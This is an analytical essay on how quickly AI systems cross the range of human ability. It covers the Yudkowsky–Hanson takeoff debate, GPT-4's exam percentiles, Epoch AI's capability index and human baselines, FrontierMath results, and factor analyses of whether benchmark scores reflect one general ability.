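AI Impacts warns that past crossing rates are less useful to forecasters if progress comes about in a substantially different way, but it suggests that the size of the human range relative to everything below it should stay the same. A new method might speed up progress equally below and within the human range. AI would then cross the range faster, but the crossing would still take up the same share of the total time.

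A forecaster who gives up on absolute times can sensibly use the share of a system's history spent crossing the human range, but that share differs so much between the old cases that the forecaster still has to choose between chess and ImageNet. Chess programs were inside the human range almost from the moment they could play a full game, so the crossing took up nearly their whole history. Image classifiers spent years below the range and then crossed it in three years.

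### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence of

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected a rise over weeks or hours. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI gradually, by accumulating knowledge about particular fields and combining specialized parts. If Hanson was right, general AI would have to improve in one field after another, and AI's slow progress on individual tasks in the past would be a natural guide to its pace.

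Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program learned Go without any human games, used one neural network where earlier versions had used two, and reached superhuman play after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side, because DeepMind had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and produced a stronger program. Hanson had treated that kind of knowledge as the main thing that would keep AI from improving quickly in many fields at once.

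Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs improved. In about two years they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, with no AI improving its own design. He admitted that the program was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate unlimited practice by playing itself. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

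The two-year figure is accurate, but it covers only the top of the human range, which Go programs took over 30 years to cross. AlphaGo Zero does show that a crossing can take decades because researchers are using the wrong method, then finish very quickly once somebody finds the right one.

Hanson had already answered an earlier version of this claim. In a post on Overcoming Bias about progress in Go, he accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but said that most value comes from many small improvements. He replied in 2017 that computer science has long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Software that does a broad range of work combines such tools in very complicated ways, he argued, and most of the effort goes into managing that complexity. He concluded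 that finding another good tool was little evidence of how soon, or how suddenly, general AI would arrive. He had estimated that at past rates of progress it might take centuries.

Critics in the discussion thought Hanson was giving the evidence too little weight, since AlphaGo Zero had improved on a complicated system by simplifying it. One participant who leaned toward Hanson said Yudkowsky's view would look better if AI systems kept gaining abilities over the long run without becoming more complicated.

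Foundation models have largely met that test. One network, trained in much the same way for every field, now does work that Hanson expected to need many specialized parts, and "centuries" looks far too long. Hanson's description of progress has held up better. Improvements have come in many steps, from several companies that stay fairly close together, and nothing has yet pulled away from the rest of the world in weeks. Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality, and Hanson about smoothness. Generality damages the reference class more than smoothness does, because it removes the assumption that AI has to advance in each field separately.

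### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said that his peers, who had rarely made clear bets against him, had made one on this question and he had won. He added that the disputed period was about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

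People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always read the chart as a claim about the vast space above Einstein, which nothing language models did could support or refute. Yudkowsky clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently village-idiot level to apparently Einstein level.

The 7 percent is the kind of figure AI Impacts' fallback requires, the share of the climb that falls within the human range. On that measure, general AI looks much more like ImageNet than like chess. But the figure depends on counting from about 1950, and for much of the time since then, few people worked on general AI and computers had very little power. It also describes an unfinished crossing.

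The simplest reading of the concession is that the old record was right. The human range is wide, the similarity of human brains is no evidence against this, and AI has been slower to cross the range than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. Several people in the discussion recalled the expectation that AI would go from nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

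The best reply is that a few years is still very short compared with the time AI took to cross the human range in chess. As late as December 2024, one participant wrote, the best available language model barely reasoned, and eight months later two systems based on language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress since then has strengthened this reply. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that one of its models had solved two open problems in black hole physics. If AI was at the bottom of the range in 2024, it took a little over two years to reach new results in theoretical physics. Solving two open problems doesn't put a model at Einstein's level, but this pace is hard to fit to a forecast of decades. Yudkowsky's concession counts heavily against a crossing in days but does little to support one as slow as in chess.

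Another participant thought the original chart might still be correct about intelligence, but that language models had reached their performance in a different way. In this view, performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and a model can make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge, including how to solve standard kinds of problems. The evidence is that models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so AI has crossed the human range more slowly than the chart suggested. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could still cross it very fast.

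The main objection is that intelligence may largely consist of knowing how to solve problems, in which case the distinction does not hold. Human infants, for instance, stand out from chimpanzees more for how readily they copy others than for general problem-solving. The evidence from learning speed is also weaker than it looks. Go and chess programs improve less than people do from a thousand games, but developers have had little reason to fix this because practice games are so easy to generate. The programs' networks are also roughly a hundred times smaller than language models.

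### Models that copy people

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argued instead that language models rose quickly to something like human level because they learned to imitate human writing. In this account, further progress is slow because anyone can collect ordinary people's text from the internet, but it is very hard to assemble a comparable collection that shows how the smartest people think. Ruthenis thought reinforcement learning was a poor substitute because it is less general and needs more computing power for the same gain.

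On this account, the slow stretch near human level is a side effect of the training method, so it isn't evidence of how far apart human minds are. A later kind of AI that learned differently might go from nothing to far beyond Einstein in a single training run, without slowing down. Neither chess programs nor language models would then be a good reference class for it. Ruthenis had predicted earlier in 2025, in *A Bear Case*, that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach general AI, though progress would continue.

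Another participant replied that there was no slowdown to explain, because measures such as the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, had risen smoothly, and if anything slightly faster after the period when developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. Ruthenis answered that the relevant comparison was within one training run, where a model improves quickly from random output to roughly human level, after which each further gain needs new research by people. A third participant suggested that the two agreed about the rate of progress but were looking at different spans of time.

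That seems right, and the same distinction applies to AlphaZero's few hours and the field's 49 years in chess. But Ruthenis's argument needs human level to be a point where progress becomes harder for the field too. A speaker in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. It would not be a coincidence for a model that only copies people, because the human level is built into the data.

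The imitation argument therefore depends on how far models can get beyond what they copy. AlphaGo Zero shows that trial and error can take a program far past human level when it can check its own results, as it can in a game. The new results in physics suggest that language models aren't limited to what people have written down. Those results fit badly with the forecast in *A Bear Case*, at least for work whose results someone can check. The imitation argument is more plausible for work where nobody can easily tell a brilliant answer from a good one, because a model then has little except human examples to learn from.

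Even if general AI needs a new method, researchers may find it soon. Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the important question is how much of a new paradigm AI needs. It lists the main discoveries behind today's models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024, with gaps of seven, five and two years. Recent discoveries may look more frequent partly because people remember the smaller recent ones, but if the next necessary step is about as big as the last few, it could arrive within years. Ruthenis could then be right that language models are the wrong reference class, but forecasters would still have little time to use a better one.

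### Whether there is one range to cross

Both sides have so far assumed that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny this. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are a great many goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so for any formula that reduces them to a single score, an equally plausible formula would give a very different score.

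Humans aren't a neutral standard either, since they learn languages easily but are slow at arithmetic and can't hold much in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have a "strange" profile, combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. One participant in the 2025 discussion similarly said language models were far below the village idiot in some respects and already past Einstein in others.

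Suppose an AI scores 60 out of 100 on office work and gains 10 points a year, and scores 10 on manual work and gains 5 points a year. If office work makes up 80 percent of the overall score, the overall score is 50 today. If manual work makes up 80 percent, the overall score will take another five and a half years to reach 50, with the office score stuck at 100 for the last year and a half. The forecast crossing date for the same AI therefore depends on the weights, and so would the traversal time.

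Someone raised the same objection on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Another reader replied that any really intelligent system should be able to adapt to many environments, so a single rating of how well it achieves its goals would still be useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that somebody still has to choose the environments.

A more practical reply is that forecasters don't need a neutral score. A government worried about AI that speeds up its own development can choose AI research as its measure and ignore the rest, much as AI Impacts chose chess ratings. The resulting date is meaningful because the measure reflects what the government cares about. The weights also matter less if a system's abilities tend to rise together, since all reasonable weightings would then give similar dates. The objection is therefore most serious for claims about "human-level AI" that don't specify the work,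 including Alexander's January 1 and January 2, and Yudkowsky's estimate that AI reached the village idiot in 2024.

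## When language models passed human baselines

An exam result at least makes clear what work was measured. Since 2023, developers have given language models many of the exams that people take, and researchers have written harder tests as those exams became too easy for the models. Most recorded crossings by foundation models come from these exams and tests.

### GPT-4 and the exams of 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on a long list of exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives estimated percentiles (the share of human test-takers a model matched or beat) for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a model from the year before. GPT-4 was the first widely noticed case of a single release crossing human levels in several fields at once.

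| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (license to practice law) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | about 25th | about 80th |
| US biology olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Chemistry (advanced high school) | 22nd–46th | 71st–88th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
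| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 exams. If the human baseline is the median test-taker, GPT-3.5 had already passed it on 12 of them. GPT-4 clearly passed it on six more and was still below it on four. On the other four, the percentile ranges are too wide to tell. So even in this famous case, language models passed the baseline earlier on some exams than on others.

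OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored it without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The model did as well on multiple-choice questions before training on human feedback as after, and OpenAI concluded that the ability came mostly from pretraining. A single round of general training had raised scores in law, biology and chemistry.

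Percentiles can make a moderate gain look enormous. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models on a 2021 exam for plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 got 51 percent of the questions right, which put it in the 3rd percentile among 1,255 residents, and GPT-4 got 78 percent, which put it in the 97th. Nearly all the residents scored between the two models, presumably because they had similar educations. AI crossed the range of plastic surgery residents in one release, but that range is far narrower than the one from an untrained person to the best surgeon.

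GPT-4's most famous result, the 90th percentile on the bar exam, also depends on the comparison group. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile compared with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed in July, and they score well below candidates in general. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Among first-time candidates, it was at about the 62nd percentile overall. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and only the 15th on the essays.

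VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the lower figure. The dispute was over which test-takers to compare GPT-4 with, since its score of about 298 out of 400 stayed the same. That score beat the average candidate in each of these comparison groups except people who had passed. GPT-4 probably had not reached the average candidate's level on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work. Estimating a rate of progress from percentiles therefore requires a fixed comparison group.

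### One scale for models and tests

A test is of little use when models get nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. No single test has stayed useful long enough to follow language models from the bottom of the human range to the top. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one score per model.

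Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. For a given model and benchmark, the predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope. The curve has the same shape as the one used in chess ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

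Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4's predicted score is σ(4 × −0.40), or about 17 percent, and GPT-5's is σ(4 × 0.65), or about 93 percent. With a slope of 1, the predicted scores would be 40 and 66 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 4, both models would get over 99 percent, so their scores would not distinguish them.

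The researchers know only the scores, so they had a computer find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested only on old benchmarks and the other only on new ones, models tested on some of each connect them, much as common opponents connect the ratings of chess players who have never met.

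The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, so its lead over GPT-5 is four-fifths of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-6 Astra is somewhat uneven across fields, scoring 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

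Epoch AI's index scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, so a chess program would have no score. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very good in their own field. The index therefore can't place the old single-task systems and the new models on the same scale, and comparing them has to rely on how long each took to cross the human range.

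### Adding people to the scale

The index ranks only AI models. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people by treating each group as another model. It collects published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorts them into groups, and uses the index's method to estimate each group's capability. It then fits a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date and finds when the line reaches each group's level.

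| Group | Estimated capability | Crossing date | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | 34.5% on MMLU (57 academic subjects); 88.4% on ScienceQA (school science) |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond (graduate science); 96.8% on GSM8K (school math); 40% on MATH level 5 (competition math); 72.4% on OSWorld (computer use) |
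| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond; 89.8% on MMLU |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | 90% on GeoBench (a geography game); 90% on MATH level 5 |

The models took 29 months to get from the average human to the domain expert. Under the linear projection, they will take another 29 months to reach the top performer, because the remaining distance is almost exactly as large. If the projection holds, the traversal time for this group of tests will be a little under five years. That is close to the three years for ImageNet and far shorter than the 20 to 49 years for most of the old cases, even though the range here stretches from paid crowd workers to an olympiad champion.

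The result depends on very few scores, as the last column shows. Most groups have two to four, and the top performer has two, one from the best player of a geography game and the other from a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The method treats them as a single imaginary person. A 90 percent score is also weak evidence of how far a person's ability exceeds the test, for the same reason that the easy benchmark above could not separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. The lab gives a 95 percent interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but it leaves out the uncertainty about where the top performer belongs.

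The lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, everyday physics and visual puzzles that are easy for people and used to be hard for models. With those included, the method rated the average human as more capable than the domain expert. This happened because the method rates a test as difficult if models do badly on it. Researchers had mostly given the easy tests to ordinary people and the hard ones to experts, so ordinary people got credit for excellent scores on tests the method rated as difficult.

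Removing those tests is defensible if the aim is to date crossings in technical and scientific work, but it also removes tests on which the average person was ahead for longer. December 2022 is the date for a person answering school science and academic multiple-choice questions, not the date when AI passed the average person in general.

### Four scales in place of one

Around the start of September 2026, the lab published a version that doesn't require this removal. It gives each person or model four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions, as a physics exam might draw mostly on mathematics and partly on reading. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The order of crossing differed between abilities.

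On the scale for scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have passed every human group, with a probability of 85 to 95 percent depending on the group. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this scale, two years before the date for passing domain experts on the single scale. On one chemistry benchmark, experts with doctorates in chemistry scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The lab thinks these results reflect the breadth of what models can recall more than their ability to do science. A broad multiple-choice test puts human experts at a disadvantage because no chemist knows all of chemistry.

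In late August 2026, the best models were just reaching the skilled generalist on agentic work, meaning long tasks done step by step on a computer. They had probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles and were still below experts. Extending the recent trend, the lab expects models to reach the domain expert on puzzles in spring 2027 and the top performer in mid-2028. It expects them to pass committees of domain experts on agentic work in mid-2027. The lab made no forecast for the fourth scale, which covers older question-answering tests, because people are ahead there only because nobody has run the latest models on those tests.

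These results come from six of the lab's ten runs, each of which searches for sets of abilities that reproduce the known scores. The other four runs produced a different answer, which places the human groups much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on puzzles. Under that answer, models will soon pass every human group on agentic work but have not yet reached the average person on puzzles.

Both answers fit the data equally well because there is so little of it. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the human groups have only a handful of scores on agentic work. The model also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so a run can estimate lower agentic ability and higher other abilities for people and still predict nearly the same scores. Even these results required the lab to assume that experts are at least as good as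 generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Better statistics won't help much more, so somebody has to give the agentic tests to more people.

Newer evidence on puzzles comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions, in which players must work out the goal and the rules. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

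This is one of the better human baselines in the record, and it is fairly demanding because each level's median excludes people who gave up on that level. It supports the six runs that put AI above the average person on puzzles. ARC Prize compared the model with the median, so the result doesn't show whether AI has passed the best puzzle-solvers. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The result also depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when it could use its developer's method for carrying its reasoning from one step to the next.

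### Research mathematics in fourteen months

FrontierMath shows how quickly models can reach the top of a benchmark. Epoch AI commissioned its problems from mathematicians and kept almost all of them unpublished. A computer can check each answer. The hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and a single one can take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Many of the problem writers spent several weeks on a small piece of research and then turned the result into one question.

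When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI wrote on its sample problems page at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 90.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own.

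Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original version after a review found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A model could have lost marks on the old version for correct mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent by solving 18 of the 48 unpublished problems. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and the model got no credit for any of them, it solved 18 of the 29 valid problems, or about 62 percent. The jump from 38 percent to over 80 percent within months was therefore probably less abrupt than it looks, though the errors can't account for the whole climb from 5 percent to 97.6 percent.

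OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, but there is no sign here that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, a difference small enough to be chance.

It is harder to say which human level GPT-6 Astra crossed, because Tier 4 has no human baseline comparable to a chess rating. The closest thing is an event where 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, together solved 35 percent of a set of FrontierMath problems. A mathematician who wrote a Tier 4 problem can solve that one, but it seems unlikely that any one person could solve nearly all 43, because they span number theory, topology, algebraic geometry and other fields. GPT-6 Astra has therefore probably passed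 the top of the human range in breadth.

Measuring depth requires a different test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models $300 worth of computing for each of 68 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. AI systems had already resolved other open problems by then. On a test made up of open problems, a low score such as Astra's 3 percent doesn't show that AI is below the best people, because no one had solved any of the problems, and any score above zero exceeds what people had managed.

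### How well anyone measured the people

All these dates rely on human scores that researchers often collected as an afterthought. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in tests of foundation models, using a checklist they based on measurement research. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably.

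*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for some basic facts. Testers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Many of the human scores in the Policy Lab's collection would do badly by this standard:

- The skilled generalist's 40 percent on competition mathematics is the score of one doctoral student in computer science, who did not especially like mathematics.
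- The 89.8 percent on MMLU is an estimate from the top of the range of student results, and no group of experts sat the full test to produce it.
- One visual benchmark has a baseline from three volunteers.
- The committee of experts in finance has a "score" of 79.6 percent that is really the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

The labels on human baselines also change. The lab called the triple gold medalist a top performer in its first version and a domain expert in its second, with the same score of 90 percent. The MMLU estimate went from domain expert to top high school student. Neither change is unreasonable, but relabeling a baseline can shift the crossing date for "experts".

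Most of these flaws probably make crossings look too early. Crowd workers paid by the task may not try very hard, and the average human's 34.5 percent on MMLU is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Experts usually work under a time limit and answer questions outside their specialty. Errors in the tests make crossings look too late, as they did in FrontierMath, because models lose points for correct answers.

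A single score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. GPT-5 Pro attempted FrontierMath Tier 4 twice and solved six problems each time, but eight distinct problems in total. It therefore solved four problems both times, and counting only those lowers its score from 13 percent to 8 percent.

Requiring repeated correct answers would lower the score even of a model that is nearly always right. Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question on an easy test correctly, and each try is independent. It would answer only about 86 percent of the questions correctly five times in a row (0.97^5). People are inconsistent too, so setting a fair crossing date on this stricter measure would require testing people repeatedly on the same questions.

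Errors in the human baselines could easily shift the date of a crossing by a year, and the top performer's by more. On the Policy Lab's scale, the best models gain about 0.8 units a year, so if the domain expert belongs half a unit higher, that crossing moves from May 2025 to about the end of the year. For the passage from average human to domain expert to have taken 20 years at this pace, the two groups would have to be about 16 units apart. The lab puts them 2 units apart, and a baseline error large enough to make up the difference is implausible. A forecaster who still expects AI to take decades to cross the human range has to argue that these tests leave out the slow part of the work, or that progress will slow down before AI reaches the top of the range.

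## Why scores in different fields rise together

GPT-4 scored higher than its predecessor on exams in law, biology and chemistry, and scores in most tested fields have kept rising together since. Models may be getting better at something all this work has in common, or developers may be working on every field at once. The game histories are much weaker evidence about general AI if the first explanation is right, so forecasters need to know how many separate abilities the scores depend on.

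### Finding dimensions in a table of scores

Suppose three models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Math | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Model C scores highest on every test and model A scores lowest. The correlation is 0.96 between math and each of the other tests, and 0.85 between law and coding.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes such a table with as few numbers per model as possible. It rescales the three tests to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Here the three weights are almost equal, so this first component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 95 percent of the variance, the total spread in the rescaled table. The second component, which has to be uncorrelated with the first, is coding minus law. It accounts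 for the other 5 percent and separates model B, which is relatively good at law and bad at coding, from the other two.

Factor analysis starts with an assumption about where the scores come from. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic form as

x = Lf + e.

For each model, x is the list of test scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The error term, e, covers whatever is specific to a single test, such as mistakes in its answer key. PCA has no error term, so it mixes what is specific to each test with what the tests share.

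A general factor is a single variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the first component, an estimate of this factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test scores. This share is usually larger for language models.

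### From three factors to one

Early studies of language models found several dimensions of ability. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting raw text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. The factors were moderately correlated, and the statistical fit was poor because the sample was small.

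In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models that had only been pretrained. Three components explained about 97 percent of the variance in their test scores. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent by itself. Using these components and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

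More recent studies mostly find one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance, and the statistical rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor.

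Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, found a smaller first component, which explained about half the variance. Burnham used benchmarks from 2023 onward, including tests of video understanding and game playing, so they were probably more varied than the ones Ruan and colleagues used. The second component was only borderline significant, but the five models at one end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Relative to their general level, Claude models were better at using computers and worse at vision and advanced math. Epoch AI's later scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show a similar contrast.

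### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Researchers use different rules to decide which components to keep, but the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both keep only one in Zhu's data. The first component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, which means it carries as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 tests. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.91. The commonly used Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning any that carries more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis compares each component with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size, which meant the second component needed to exceed 1.57.

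The Kaiser rule becomes easier to pass as the number of tests grows. Zhu cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors, using this rule together with a threshold for total variance. With 44 tests, a component needs only 2.3 percent of the variance to pass the Kaiser rule. The two studies could therefore have fairly similar data, even though Zhu's found one factor and the other found eight.

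The choice of tests matters too. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of how well models predict raw text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on the language modeling factor and better on the reasoning factor, with correlations of −0.50 and 0.44 respectively. A set of tests without raw text would not have shown this split.

The choice of models may matter most. If a sample includes both tiny and enormous models, the enormous ones will score higher on nearly every test, and the first component will mostly measure size. Kearns found this problem in a large public collection of scores. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted.

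Companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations, and the 95 percent interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better methods.

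Krakauer reports that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, falling from 92 to 64 percent of the variance. But the later figure comes from four models on four tests, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has one dominant dimension, so the weakening either did not last or was never large.

### Deep and contingent worlds

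Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to improve separately, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

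Scores in different fields can rise together whether or not a single general ability is improving. Suppose models A, B and C in the table above are one company's releases from 2022, 2024 and 2026. The company may have found better ways to train a single general ability, or its math, law and coding teams may each have made steady progress without sharing ideas. The correlations are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.85 either way. Adding more models to the table would not help distinguish these cases if all the companies behaved like this one.

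Predicting a model's score in one field from its scores in others doesn't show that ability in one field helps in another. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of professional or multistep work from the other eleven in the set. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the held-out scores, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81 percent. But if every company pays for progress in every field, a model's math score will predict its office-work score even though neither ability helps the other.

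Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why scores on different tests rise together. Spearman thought the correlations among human test scores came from a single mental capacity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that they could also arise if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small abilities, all equally important, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6 (36/60), even though there is no general ability. Krakauer thinks language models raise the same question, with the added problem that later models are better at almost everything. In Thomson's account, which falls between Burnham's two worlds, work on one field helps another to the extent that they use the same abilities.

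In a deep world, the separate histories of AI in chess, Go and eye scans are a poor reference class for general AI, because they come from a time when an advance in one field did little for the others. As its one general ability improved, a model would cross the human range in many fields at nearly the same time.

In a contingent world, a general model is closer to many single-task efforts sold under one name. Grace's old assumption that AI crosses the human range at different times in different fields would then make sense again, and the dates would depend on when somebody pays for the work. The crossings need not take decades, as they did in chess, because a developer's teams all start from the same pretrained model, use the same training methods, and have far more money than the people who wrote chess programs. Burnham sees no obvious limit to how many fields developers can cover this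 way, but he writes that in such a world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." If investment fell sharply, progress would slow everywhere, and models might have barely improved in fields that nobody had paid for.

Burnham treats the Claude component as weak evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math as a side effect. Developers are also buying a lot of training material for particular industries, which would be odd if any good material improved performance in every field. But they might buy it even if it also helped in other fields.

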